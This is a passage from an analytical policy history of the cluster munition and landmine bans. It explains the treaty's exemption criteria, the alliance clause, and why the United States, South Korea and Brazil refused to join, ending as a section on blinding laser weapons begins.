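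The Iraq war gave Britain reasons both to keep cluster munitions and to give them up. The army had used the M85 there recently and on a large scale, which suggests that commanders valued it, and Britain resisted treaty wording on past users' responsibility for clearance. But the duds around Basra gave campaigners a British example alongside the Israeli one. The government still defended the M85 for about five years after firing it in Iraq. The war may have made Britain more vulnerable to pressure, but something later had to make that pressure decisive.

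The hardest explanation to rule out is the concession on joint operations, which lets members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions. Britain and several other American allies treated it as a condition of joining. Borrie argues that leaked American diplomatic cables support the view that Washington manufactured the issue to slow its allies' progress towards a ban. If so, the clause removed one of the strongest reasons for Britain to stay out. It does not explain why Britain gave up the M85, since it did nothing to protect Britain's own stocks.

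Britain also did not get everything it wanted for its alliance with the United States. It was legally responsible for American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and feared breaking the treaty if the Americans stored cluster munitions there. Many delegations opposed a hosting clause that would have removed this risk, and Britain joined without it. It never had to decide whether to join without the joint-operations clause as well, so we cannot know from the record whether campaigners' pressure and the promise of credit alone would have been enough to make it join.

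## What the cluster munition treaty left legal

Britain gave up its M85 shells in Dublin, but Germany, France and Sweden kept artillery shells that also release explosive submunitions. Germany's SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS carry two each, which would make them cluster munitions in the everyday sense, but Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions excludes them from its definition. All three governments gave up other cluster munitions, but their armies could still lawfully use these shells against tanks and their firms could still make and sell them.

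Both shells are sensor-fuzed munitions for ordinary 155 mm guns. Each opens above the target area and pushes out two submunitions, which spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. A submunition that recognises an armoured vehicle fires a slug of metal down through the roof. One that finds no target is meant to blow itself up.

Rheinmetall and Diehl, two German arms makers, make SMArt 155 through a joint company. Bofors in Sweden and Nexter in France make BONUS. Nexter was formerly Giat Industries, which made the Ogre, so the treaty banned one of the French company's shells and left another legal.

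France had concluded before the final conference that it would lose little. A French official told Borrie that the defence ministry reviewed its stockpile during 2007 and found most of it to be of limited use. The French army had never considered cluster munitions as versatile as some other European armies did, and BONUS, which remained legal, could fill at least part of the gap. It is unclear from the record whether the low military value of the stockpile or the legal substitute mattered more. Sweden had less reason to be satisfied. It entered the Oslo process determined to keep its existing weapons, but it lost the BK-90, an aircraft weapon whose submunitions had electronic fail-safe devices.

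### From Germany's draft to Norway's

Germany was the first to press for the distinction. It adopted an eight-point national position on cluster munitions in 2006, and at the Oslo conference in February 2007 it would have liked the declaration to include its own definition. In April it circulated a draft protocol for the CCW at a Red Cross expert meeting in Montreux. The draft would have banned "unreliable" and "inaccurate" cluster munitions at once and let armies use the rest for another ten years. It counted a munition as reliable if it failed no more than 1% of the time. Germany meant to replace its own stocks with what it called Sensor Fuzed Area Munitions. Critics objected that nobody could verify the 1% failure rate, and that the draft called a weapon accurate if it worked only within a "target area", without defining that term.

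A ban on those terms would have suited German industry, since armies that scrapped their old shells would have needed new ones. But governments defended the sensor-fuzed shells on military grounds, and the commercial motive is only inferred from who made the shells.

The first draft treaty in the Oslo process, which Peru circulated for the Lima conference in May 2007, came close to what Germany wanted. It defined cluster munitions very broadly and exempted little except weapons with sensor-fuzed submunitions. The Vienna text that December left the exceptions blank, so supporters of these weapons had to win the exemption again.

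Norway had started the treaty process, but like France it wanted to keep weapons such as BONUS legal. At the Wellington conference in February 2008, its delegates surprised some of the states that wanted a total ban by insisting that Norway had never thought every weapon with submunitions should be banned. France also wanted to protect the APACHE, an air-launched missile that drops charges on runways. When the Norwegian scientist Ove Dullum suggested in Wellington that the definition could use weight, French military advisers saw a way to keep the APACHE legal. French and Norwegian officials then held their own talks, some of them in Paris.

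Earlier proposals for exemptions had mostly relied on a single feature, such as a low number of submunitions, a self-destruct device or a flat line of fire. Norway's proposal in the first week in Dublin required a weapon to have several at once. Australia, Canada and France, which had previously backed exemptions for weapons like the M85, supported it. MacKay, who was chairing the talks, put four of the conditions into the text he sent to the conference president on 22 May. He left out the weight condition because he thought some delegations did not understand its purpose. This alarmed the French, and early in the second week Norway resubmitted its proposal with an explanation. The final text has two weight limits.

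### The five tests

Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets five criteria, whose stated purpose is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The CBU-97 in the table is an American aircraft bomb, also called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

| Test | SMArt 155 | BONUS | Shell with M85s | CBU-97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Pass (2) | Pass (2) | Fail (49) | Fail (40) |
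| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Each can detect and engage a single target object | Pass | Pass | Fail (no sensor) | Pass |
| Electronic self-destruction | Pass | Pass | Fail (burning delay) | Probable pass |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Pass | Pass | Fail (none) | Probable pass |
| Status under the treaty | Legal | Legal | Banned | Banned |

The M85 fails every test, and it misses the weight requirement by a wide margin. At the 4 kg minimum, 49 submunitions would weigh 196 kg, more than four times as much as a whole 155 mm shell. Each submunition in the French Ogre weighed 244 grams, about a sixteenth of the minimum.

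The CBU-97 is a harder case because it works much like the two legal shells. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four small warheads with their own sensors. Textron, its American maker, argued that it was not a cluster munition because it attacked individual targets and had several back-ups to make it inert if it failed. Counting the warheads gives 40 submunitions, each below the treaty's 4 kg minimum. Counting the canisters instead would meet the weight minimum, but the treaty requires fewer than ten submunitions and there are ten canisters.

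The limits on number and weight affect shells and bombs differently. The minimum weight is the main limit on a 155 mm shell, which weighs about 45 kg and so could never hold more than eleven submunitions that heavy. A bomb the size of the CBU-97 weighs more than 400 kg and could hold about a hundred, so the cap on number keeps it from covering a wide area.

*Breaking New Ground* (Docherty 2009), a legal analysis of the treaty, links the number, weight and targeting tests to the area a weapon affects. The weight minimum stops manufacturers from shrinking submunitions to pack in more of them. The two electronic tests concern duds. Self-destruction needs a working mechanism, and King and colleagues had shown how often the M85's mechanism failed. Self-deactivation usually means the battery runs flat, so it can succeed even when something else in the submunition breaks. But it leaves the explosive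 on the ground, where someone collecting scrap metal could set it off.

Docherty lists only three munitions that meet the treaty's criteria for exemption: SMArt 155, BONUS and the American SADARM. Each carries two submunitions, and SADARM had already gone out of production.

The treaty's basic definition also sets an upper weight limit. It covers only submunitions under 20 kg, so a weapon that drops heavier charges falls outside the ban without having to meet the five tests. France kept APACHE this way, so it had protected two of its weapons when it accepted the treaty. It sent its M26 rockets and the Ogre to be destroyed.

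### Who had to prove what

The exemption is narrow largely because of the order in which the drafters worked. In the CCW, critics of cluster munitions had to show that a weapon broke existing law or caused unusual harm, and its owners could reply that commanders only had to use it properly. A text like Germany's, which separated good cluster munitions from bad ones, would have left much of that burden on the critics. They would have had to disprove the makers' figures weapon by weapon, often with evidence that existed only after a war.

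The Vienna text reversed this by banning everything first, so a weapon stayed banned unless there was evidence to exempt it. Campaigners added the condition that a weapon could escape the ban only if it did not have the effects of a cluster munition. They called this an exclusion, and distinguished it from an exception, which would let a state keep a real cluster munition for its own convenience. After the Lebanon study, the M85's owners could not show that it met this standard.

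But MacKay questioned both sides. Most governments in Dublin wanted no exemptions, and about half a dozen of them, including Mexico, Zambia and Lebanon, were especially active in his talks. His text for the president noted a formal proposal to delete the paragraph on exemptions. Before the conference he had said he would ask such states about the weapons they wanted to ban, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" For the sensor-fuzed shells SMArt and BONUS they could not, because no army had used either in combat. The burden of proof therefore fell on the M85's defenders and, for the sensor-fuzed shells, at least partly on their opponents. MacKay also asked delegates to discuss what an exemption might look like, without asking them to accept one. According to MacKay, this gradually persuaded the opponents.

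Richard Moyes of the British group Landmine Action, who led for the campaigners on the definition, chose to help shape the paragraph because he thought that only opposing it would leave them without influence. He argued that what defines a cluster munition is that it spreads explosive force over an area, which would exempt SMArt and cover nearly everything else under discussion. Many campaigners were furious. Their banner in the conference building demanded no exceptions, no delays and no loopholes, and some accused their negotiators of giving away too much. The negotiators thought the result was better than they had hoped for.

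Reversing the burden of proof kept the exemption small, but the exemption probably exists mainly because Norway, France and Germany all wanted it.

### Whether the exemption favours rich producers

The complaint that the rules favoured rich countries predates the exemption. When Germany presented its draft protocol in 2007, some CCW members disliked its reliance on technology they did not have and might never be able to afford. The treaty has the same problem, because a state that gives up cheap cluster shells and wants a legal replacement must develop a sophisticated one or buy it from one of the few countries able to make it. Brazil later used the exemption to justify staying out of the treaty.

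Defenders reply that the treaty bans a kind of harm that these weapons do not cause. The legal case against cluster munitions supports them. According to a note published by the United Nations, the main charge is indiscriminate effect, and few people have seriously argued that cluster munitions cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. A shell with two vehicle-seeking submunitions does not saturate an area.

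The SMArt shell also leaves far fewer duds. A hundred M85 shells release 4,900 submunitions, and at the failure rate of about 10% found in southern Lebanon, about 490 would not explode. A hundred SMArt shells release 200 submunitions and would leave about 20 duds even at the same failure rate, which is a deliberately harsh assumption.

This defence has a weakness because it rested on design and testing, as the case for the M85 did until people counted duds after a war. When Docherty wrote in 2009, only SADARM had been used in combat, in Iraq in 2003. Ukraine has since fired both SMArt and BONUS. The small number of submunitions is a safer argument than the fail-safe devices because it does not depend on any device working.

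Neither point answers the complaint about fairness, because the shells can be much less dangerous than the weapons the treaty bans and still give the countries that make them a commercial advantage. But wealth alone did not protect a producer. The treaty banned weapons from Britain, Sweden, Spain and the United States. It helped to be at the conference with a proposal that other governments could support. Textron had briefed researchers and campaigners directly, but the United States stayed away from the Dublin conference, and the limits that exempted the European shells did not exempt Textron's bomb.

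Docherty, who lobbied for Human Rights Watch at the talks, argues that the treaty contains no exceptions, because the weapons it excludes are not cluster munitions. She concedes that a treaty without exclusions would have been stronger.

### Fighting alongside allies that kept the weapon

Article 21 protects alliances while keeping the ban on members' own cluster munitions. Alliances needed this protection because Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar rule, but in Wellington, Australia presented a paper with eleven co-sponsors, including Germany, France and Sweden, arguing that the rule would cause more difficulty for cluster munitions than for landmines.

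According to the paper, armies had little use for mines in fast-moving coalition wars, and an officer on a joint staff could step aside when mines were discussed. Allies were more likely to plan to use cluster munitions, often at short notice. A soldier under fire who calls for air support may have no say over which bomb the aircraft drops. If it was a cluster bomb, the soldier might have broken the law by asking for help. Norway, a NATO member, answered that armed forces were already solving most such problems in practice.

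In Dublin, the Irish president of the conference gave the question to a Swiss diplomat, Christine Schraner Burgener. Switzerland belonged to the group of governments that wanted a narrower ban, but as a neutral country it had no alliance to protect. Delegates soon decided to leave Article 1 alone and write a separate article, which has four paragraphs:

- Members must encourage other states to join.
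- They must tell those states about their own obligations and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions.
- "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", members may take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use the weapon.
- They may still not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is entirely theirs.

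Governments disagree about how much the third paragraph allows. Some think it suspends the ban on assistance during joint operations, so that only the acts listed in the fourth paragraph remain forbidden. On that view, a member's officers could help plan an attack in which an ally fires cluster munitions. Others think it only confirms that a member may fight alongside such an ally, and that any deliberate help in using the weapon is still illegal.

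Docherty takes the narrower view, arguing that the article would otherwise oblige members to discourage the use of cluster munitions while allowing them to help with it. This is a strong argument, but the negotiators left the wording open enough for both camps to sign. The Cluster Munition Coalition called the article the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". The United States had laid no mines since 1991, and Docherty hoped that stigma would likewise make it unlikely to use cluster munitions, leaving the dispute largely academic. Since 2023, however, the United States has supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine.

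The article mattered more to some producers than to others. Sweden was outside NATO in 2008 and worried less about joint operations. The dispute over hosting foreign stocks mattered little to France, which had no American bases, or to Germany, whose agreements with Washington left it without legal jurisdiction over the American bases on its soil. Both still wanted legal protection for their soldiers on joint operations.

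### Instalaza's mortar bomb

The Spanish firm Instalaza made the MAT-120, a 120 mm mortar bomb with 21 submunitions that had electronic fuzes and fail-safe devices. Spain made a late attempt in Dublin to exempt weapons with these features. The final text still banned the MAT-120 because it had too many submunitions, and each was far too light and had no means of finding a target.

Spain declared a moratorium in July 2008, signed the treaty that December and ratified it in June 2009, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' country summary *Spain* (2024). In 2011 the government reported that Instalaza and another company, Fabricaciones Extremeñas, had closed their production lines.

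Instalaza claimed almost €40 million from the Spanish state for lost future orders, according to *Supplier of Libyan cluster bombs claims compensation*, an article by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. The firm had sold MAT-120 cluster bombs to Libya in 2008, before Spain ratified the treaty, and was pressing its claim in 2011, when the bombs turned up in Libya's civil war.

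The Monitor reports a larger sum, €59.9 million, for damages and profits from cancelled sales to seven countries. Spain's High Court rejected the claim, according to press reports in 2014. As in Italy, there is no sign that the state bought the industry's consent. The government tried to save the product but failed, and the manufacturer bore the loss.

The loss did not ruin Instalaza, which had other weapons to sell. In June 2026 Instalaza announced in *The Marine Infantry chooses the HISPANO MPW* that Spain's marines had bought its new anti-tank rocket launcher, and linked to press reports that put the order at €21.6 million.

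## The United States, South Korea and Brazil refuse

The United States, South Korea and Brazil stayed out of the cluster munition treaty, so their manufacturers avoided the kind of loss that Spain left Instalaza to absorb on its mortar bomb. The United States and South Korea also stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, which Brazil was among the first to sign. All three governments cited security or principle when they refused the cluster munition treaty. Military reasons explain the American and South Korean refusals fairly well but explain little about Brazil's. The Brazilian armed forces held few cluster munitions and had never fired one, while a Brazilian company sold them abroad.

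### The carve-outs Washington wanted in 1997

In September 1997, American negotiators went to the final mine ban talks in Oslo asking for two exceptions and a delay of several years. One exception would have let the United States keep anti-personnel mines in South Korea, where commanders expected them to slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, less than 60 kilometres from the border.

The second concerned mixed systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with a smaller number of anti-personnel mines. The anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines on foot. One such system is Volcano, a dispenser that the army mounts on trucks and helicopters. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) gives its capacity as up to 960 mines over 32 acres (13 hectares). In the original mix, one mine in six was anti-personnel, so a full load included 160 mines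 that the treaty would ban.

American officials complained that the draft let other armies protect their anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices but banned the American method, which was to scatter anti-personnel mines among them. They had a point, though a scattered anti-personnel mine can kill anyone who walks past, not only someone who tampers with it. Other delegations refused both American requests. An exception for one dangerous border would have made it hard to deny the next government that asked. The United States could not block the text because the rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. On 17 September, the day before delegates adopted it, President Bill Clinton announced that he would not sign.

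Industry seems to have mattered little, since American factories have made no anti-personnel mines since 1997. South Korea had no plans to join the treaty, so it would have kept its own minefields even if the United States had joined. The bigger problem in Korea was that an American general was due to command South Korean troops in a war, and the treaty forbids members to assist anyone in using mines.

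### A mine policy that changes with the president

In 1998 Clinton said that the United States would join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it found alternatives to its mines. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004, and American policy has changed direction four times since.

| Year | President | Making and buying anti-personnel mines | Using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Only self-destructing mines | Anywhere, with long-lived mines phased out by the end of 2010 |
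| 2014 | Barack Obama | Stopped | Korean Peninsula only |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | Only self-destructing mines | Anywhere |
| 2022 | Joe Biden | Stopped | Korean Peninsula only |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Only self-destructing mines | Anywhere |

The United States came closest to joining the treaty in 2014. In June the Obama administration announced that it would no longer produce, acquire or replace anti-personnel mines, and in September it gave up using them outside Korea, according to *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*, a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. It also said that it was looking for a way to join. Officials disclosed only one use of the weapon since 1991, of a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Just Security, an online forum on security law. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called mines "a valuable tool in the arsenal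 of the United States". The administration asked the Pentagon to model how to defend South Korea without them, and left office without joining the treaty.

The first Trump administration cancelled the policy in January 2020, arguing in the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* that the limits could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. That argument applies to any war against a strong opponent, so Korea was no longer the main issue.

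Biden restored most of the Obama policy in June 2022 and promised to destroy the mines not set aside for South Korea's defence, as The Washington Times (2022) reported. Despite his own rule on exports, his administration agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty, and agreed to a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

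The latest reversal came on 2 December 2025, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the geographic limit, let regional commanders approve the use of mines, and stopped the destruction of working mines. He argued that mines force an enemy into places where American fire can concentrate, using fewer troops and less ammunition. He also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, with interim rules until he signs one. In March 2026 weapons experts reported that American aircraft had scattered mines near Shiraz in Iran, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. Those were anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover.

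### Compliance without membership

In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Adam Bower tries to explain why the United States adopted nearly all of the mine ban it refused to sign. He points to rhetorical entrapment, the mechanism Petrova saw in Britain. Campaigners and sympathetic American politicians drew officials into a long argument about what mines do to civilians. Successive administrations tried to soften the criticism by increasingly accepting the campaigners' description of the problem, while still rejecting the treaty. Each concession led the armed forces to look for other technologies and adjust their doctrine, tactics and purchasing, which narrowed later officials' choices. By 2014, in Bower's account, the United States had in effect abandoned the weapon, even though its forces were fighting in several parts of the world.

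The account explains events well up to 2014 and less well afterwards. It implies that two decades of American concessions should have been hard for a new president to undo, but Trump undid them twice. A successor could cancel them with a memorandum because they were presidential policy, whereas Britain's concessions had led to a treaty that parliament put into law.

Hegseth did keep the ban on persistent mines, which do not destroy or disable themselves. All American mines must still self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. This is stricter than the 1996 mines protocol, which allows some long-lived mines. The ban has probably lasted because self-destructing mines do most of what commanders want from the older kind. American policy has gone back and forth on restrictions that would leave the army without a substitute.

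### The one per cent rule for cluster munitions

The United States tried to make cluster munitions more reliable instead of giving them up. In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen said that submunitions approved for production from fiscal year 2005 should work at least 99% of the time. On 19 June 2008, three weeks after delegates in Dublin adopted the treaty, a later defense secretary, Robert Gates, said that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, a regional commander had to approve the use of any that left more. Gates promised that the limit "will not be waived".

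His 1% limit was looser than it appears because it counted only submunitions that failed "after arming". Submunitions that never armed, as could happen with the M85, did not count against the limit even though they would be left unexploded on the ground.

The limit never took effect, because in 2017 the first Trump administration postponed it indefinitely and let the armed forces keep their existing stocks until better weapons replaced them. That policy was still in force in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). American forces last used cluster munitions in Yemen in 2009. Reports that American or Israeli forces used them in Iran more recently remain unverified, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

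Congress had imposed a similar standard on exports in 2009 and has renewed it every year. It allows the United States to transfer only cluster munitions that work at least 99% of the time. Biden bypassed the rule with a law that lets the president provide weapons when he judges this vital to American security. Between July 2023 and October 2024 his administration announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, without saying how many munitions it sent. Biden justified the first transfer by citing a shortage of ordinary artillery shells. Congress failed to stop it, as Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military policy, notes. Some of the cluster shells went through Germany, a party to the treaty.

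The war in Ukraine gave the old stocks a new use, and other states that had refused the ban noticed. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was ready to let Turkey send its American-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine, in a $256 million deal that also includes rocket launchers. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 M26 rockets and 70 ballistic missiles, containing just over ten million submunitions in total. In 1994 the American army retired the guns that fired those shells, and France scrapped its M26 rockets under the treaty. If Turkey had scrapped its stocks under the treaty too, it would have had little to sell. A government deciding whether to give up an ageing stockpile can now see what it might be worth.

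The United States is also buying cluster munitions again, under a contract worth at least $210 million with an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia cast the only other vote against. Three months later Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran for firing an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition" at Israel, although American policy treats the same type as lawful.

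### The opponents' case

The fullest American argument against joining comes from Groves and Bromund (2011), in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Campaigners said cluster munitions were a weapon from the Cold War, when armies expected to meet large formations of tanks. Groves and Bromund replied that nobody knows what future wars will look like. They argued that some will be counterinsurgencies in cities and others battles between well-armed states, and that an army planning only for the first kind invites enemies to fight the second.

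The war in Ukraine has borne out the refusing states' view that cluster munitions are militarily useful. Both armies have dug in under heavy artillery fire and have used cluster munitions throughout. The campaigners' claim that the weapon had little military use now looks like the weakest part of their case, though the treaty is based on harm to civilians, not on that claim.

Their second argument is that the alternatives are worse. Without cluster munitions, an army would either leave a target alone or hit it with many unitary shells, which have a single large warhead. The three states say these shells cause more damage around the target, and that an unexploded one is more dangerous than a dud submunition. That may be true of each dud, but a cluster shell can leave many more of them. The American M483A1 holds 88 submunitions. If 1% of submunitions and 1% of unitary shells failed to explode,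 it would take 88 unitary shells to leave as many duds as one M483A1.

They also object to how the treaty was made. They argue that consensus matters in writing the laws of war because a rule that the main military powers reject expresses an opinion and does not bind those powers. In their view, a ban that nobody can verify or enforce would restrain only the states that keep their word. It might also encourage insurgents to hide among civilians, since the treaty makes the presence of civilians a reason to give up a weapon. Groves and Bromund accept that duds are a problem, and point out that the United States paid for about a third of the world's mine and ordnance clearance up to 2008. They wanted a CCW protocol that would make the weapons more reliable.

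The two authors say little in defense of American manufacturers. They complain that the treaty would ban some of the most advanced weapons in the arsenal, a description that fits Textron's CBU-97, but they defend such weapons for their accuracy. This is what one would expect if military need drove the refusal, though a weapon's advocates have good reason to present it as a military need.

### South Korea: the border and the exporters

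Every year since 2015, when it first abstained on the UN resolution, South Korea has said that it shares the humanitarian concern but cannot join because of "the unique security situation on the Korean peninsula". When other states signed in December 2008, one official said more bluntly that "considering the current relations between the North and the South, we can't sign". The South Korean profile in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* includes these statements and leaked American diplomatic cables that show what officials said in private.

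The cables suggest that the public reason was sincere. In 2007 a senior defence official told the Americans that more than 90% of South Korea's cluster munitions had no self-destruct device, and that adding one would cost too much. The ministry said it could not replace its stocks with effective alternatives for at least 20 years. South Korea considered sending an observer to the first Oslo conference because it worried that campaigners would take over the issue, as they had with landmines. It decided not to go, on the understanding that the United States and Britain would stay away too. Britain did attend, and accepted the ban 15 months later.

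South Korea and Britain both relied on American protection, but their alliances with the United States therefore pushed them in opposite directions. Britain could join once the treaty let its forces fight beside an ally that kept the weapon. That concession didn't help South Korea, which wanted the weapon for its own army and expected to need it at home.

In 2008 South Korea's defence ministry ordered that any new cluster munitions it acquired must have a failure rate of no more than 1%, and that it should work towards replacing them in the long run. The country kept buying and making them. In 2011 the manufacturer Hanwha made 42,800 artillery shells with submunitions and 6,150 rockets for multiple launchers. In 2012 South Korea arranged to buy 367 of Textron's CBU-105 bombs, a guided version of the CBU-97, for $325 million. Officials said that no South Korean company made cluster munitions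 in 2016 or 2020, but in 2026 the Monitor's researchers again found evidence of new production.

Border defence does not explain South Korea's exports. In 2004 the company Poongsan agreed to produce shells jointly with Pakistan's state ordnance factories. In 2008 Hanwha sold Pakistan rockets that each carried nine M73 submunitions, the type that Britain was about to give up. South Korea could have stopped such sales and kept its own stocks, but it has never adopted a moratorium on exports. The government keeps export figures secret, so the size of the trade is unknown.

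Hanwha's sale of its cluster munitions business suggests that the business was not worth much. Investors in Europe had begun to avoid makers of cluster munitions, and Norway's state pension fund had excluded Poongsan in 2006 and Hanwha in 2008. Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero to Produce Cheonmu Guided Missiles in Poland* reports that Hanwha moved the business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, so that it would not hinder fundraising in Europe. Park's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business* reports that Hanwha then sold 78% of the shares for 7.8 billion won to a company set up mainly by the employees who were moving with the business. That price values the whole business at 10 billion won, roughly $9 million, though a sale to the staff may understate its worth. In January 2026 Norway, which had started the Oslo process, agreed to buy 16 rocket launchers with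 guided missiles from Hanwha for about $922 million (Hanwha 2026).

A firm that gives a product this little attention is unlikely to have kept its government out of a treaty. South Korea would probably have refused even if it had imported all its shells.

### Brazil: a ban on mines and a trade in rockets

Brazil was one of the first states to sign the Mine Ban Treaty and has been a member since 1999. At the treaty's 2019 review conference, it called the ban "a hallmark in the international efforts to mitigate humanitarian suffering" (*IV Conferência de Exame da Convenção de Ottawa*, 2019). But Brazil stayed away from the Dublin negotiations on cluster munitions and has never joined the resulting treaty. Unlike South Korea, it has no hostile army threatening its borders.

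The stated objections have hardly changed since 2008. In its *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution L.20* (2023), Brazil argues that the Oslo process ran parallel to the CCW and weakened it. It also argues that the treaty has "serious loopholes", because it lets states keep cluster munitions with sophisticated mechanisms that only a few countries with advanced industries can make, and that Article 21, on joint operations with states outside the treaty, undermines the treaty's effect.

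Brazil's objection to negotiating outside the CCW is hard to reconcile with its own record. It signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments also negotiated outside the CCW, and still praises it. Brazil may sincerely value the CCW, and it has also backed negotiating autonomous weapons rules there.

Brazil's complaint about loopholes has more substance. The Monitor's researchers call it false because sensor-fuzed shells are not cluster munitions under the treaty's definition, but this only restates the definition that Brazil objects to. The better reply is that Brazil preferred a CCW protocol that would have allowed many more cluster munitions than the treaty does. A government that objected to the loopholes could also have joined the treaty, given up its own weapons and argued for closing them.

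Brazil had little military need for cluster munitions. In 2010 the defence ministry told a congressional hearing that the stockpile was limited and that the air force would soon destroy its cluster bombs because they were out of date. At the same hearing a commercial director of Avibras, the country's main rocket maker, said that it earned $60–70 million a year from cluster munitions. Both statements are in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2022). The director had reason to overstate the figure, but losing even half that sum would have been serious.

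Most of Brazil's customers were in the Middle East. Avibras's ASTROS launchers fire rockets that can carry submunitions, and Brazil exported these rockets to Iran, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Saudi forces fired them at Iraqi troops in 1991, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen used them several times between 2015 and 2017. From 2015 to 2018, Jacareí, Avibras's home town, exported more than $400 million of ammunition of all kinds to Saudi Arabia, according to The Brazilian Report, a news site. A second company, Target, sold cluster bombs to Zimbabwe in 2001 and 2002.

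The state also subsidised the industry. Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Brasil dá incentivos fiscais para armamento banido pela ONU* describes a programme of tax breaks for arms makers, including Avibras, worth 60 million reais in 2014. It also says that the larger ASTROS rockets carry 70 bomblets of less than 4 kg each. That is at least seven times as many as the treaty's exemption permits, and each bomblet is too light to qualify. Avibras could have kept the launchers and sold rockets with a single warhead, but it would have lost the part of the business its director described to Congress.

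Brazil's government came close to changing its policy in June 2008, when the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, called cluster munitions inhumane, said that states should eliminate them and indicated that Brazil would review its position. By November the government was saying that the treaty did not balance humanitarian concerns with defence needs. Members of congress introduced bills to ban the weapon in 2009, 2012 and 2019, but none got past committee. Jair Bolsonaro, then a deputy, wrote the opinion that recommended rejecting the first. Unlike in the United States, the policy has stayed the same under presidents of the left and the right.

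No Brazilian official has said on record that the government refused for Avibras's sake, so the commercial motive is an inference from Brazil's different decisions on two weapons. Brazil had made anti-personnel mines but had no mine trade comparable to its rocket trade, and it gave up mines willingly. It kept cluster munitions, which its own forces had never used but a domestic company was selling. That trade may since have faded. By 2022 it was unclear whether Avibras still made cluster munitions, and its website no longer mentioned them. Brazil kept abstaining on the UN resolution, so its refusal may now rest less on money and more on habit and its stated principles.

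### The protocol that failed in 2011

All three states offered an alternative, a new CCW protocol on cluster munitions. Russian resistance had helped to stall work on cluster munitions in the CCW in 2006, which was one reason Norway and others left to negotiate separately in the Oslo process. The CCW talks continued after the Oslo process produced its treaty, and the CCW's review conference in Geneva considered a final draft in November 2011.

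The draft would have immediately banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have stayed legal if they failed no more than 1% of the time or had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device. Governments could have delayed meeting this standard for up to 12 years.

Under the draft, each refusing state would have kept what it most wanted. Its terms were close to the 1% rules that the American and South Korean defence ministries had already adopted in 2008. Avibras said that its rockets had a reliable self-destruct device, and if that was true, they would have met the draft's terms. The M85 would also have met them, despite its record in southern Lebanon.

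Supporters of the cluster munition ban blocked a weaker agreement under the CCW. About 50 governments, including Norway, Austria and Mexico, declared that they could not accept the text. Most of them had signed or joined the treaty banning the weapons. They could do this because the CCW works by consensus, a rule that had protected the weapon's owners in 2006. They feared that a second treaty would give legal cover to weapons that the first had banned, because a government accused of using cluster munitions could reply that it was following the CCW.

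The United States argued that the draft would bind the states that held most of the world's stocks and had no intention of joining the ban. American officials said that the immediate prohibition alone would have covered more than two million of their own munitions. The offer was substantial, and its failure mattered. The 1% limit that the United States had set for itself was only a policy, so Washington broke no treaty when it postponed the limit in 2017.

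But the protocol would have done less than this suggests. The 12-year delay would have run into 2024 at the earliest, so when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States could still have held and used newer shells that failed the standard. Turkey began making American-designed cluster munitions under licence in 1987, so the immediate ban would not have covered those either. The protocol's failure effectively ended the CCW's work on the weapon, and neither Brazil nor South Korea has proposed reviving that work.

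## Blinding lasers: a ban the major powers accepted

CCW members failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2011, but in 1995 they had banned blinding laser weapons, which military powers were developing. They adopted the protocol on 13 October at a review conference in Vienna. The United States, Russia and China all accepted it, although any of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule. All three have since joined it, the United States only in 2009.

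The protocol falls short of a humanitarian ban because it forbids using or transferring blinding laser weapons but not making or storing them. Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four others objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Doswald-Beck (1996) describes the talks in detail in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She took part as a lawyer for the Red Cross, which wanted a stricter text.

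### The lasers on sale in 1995

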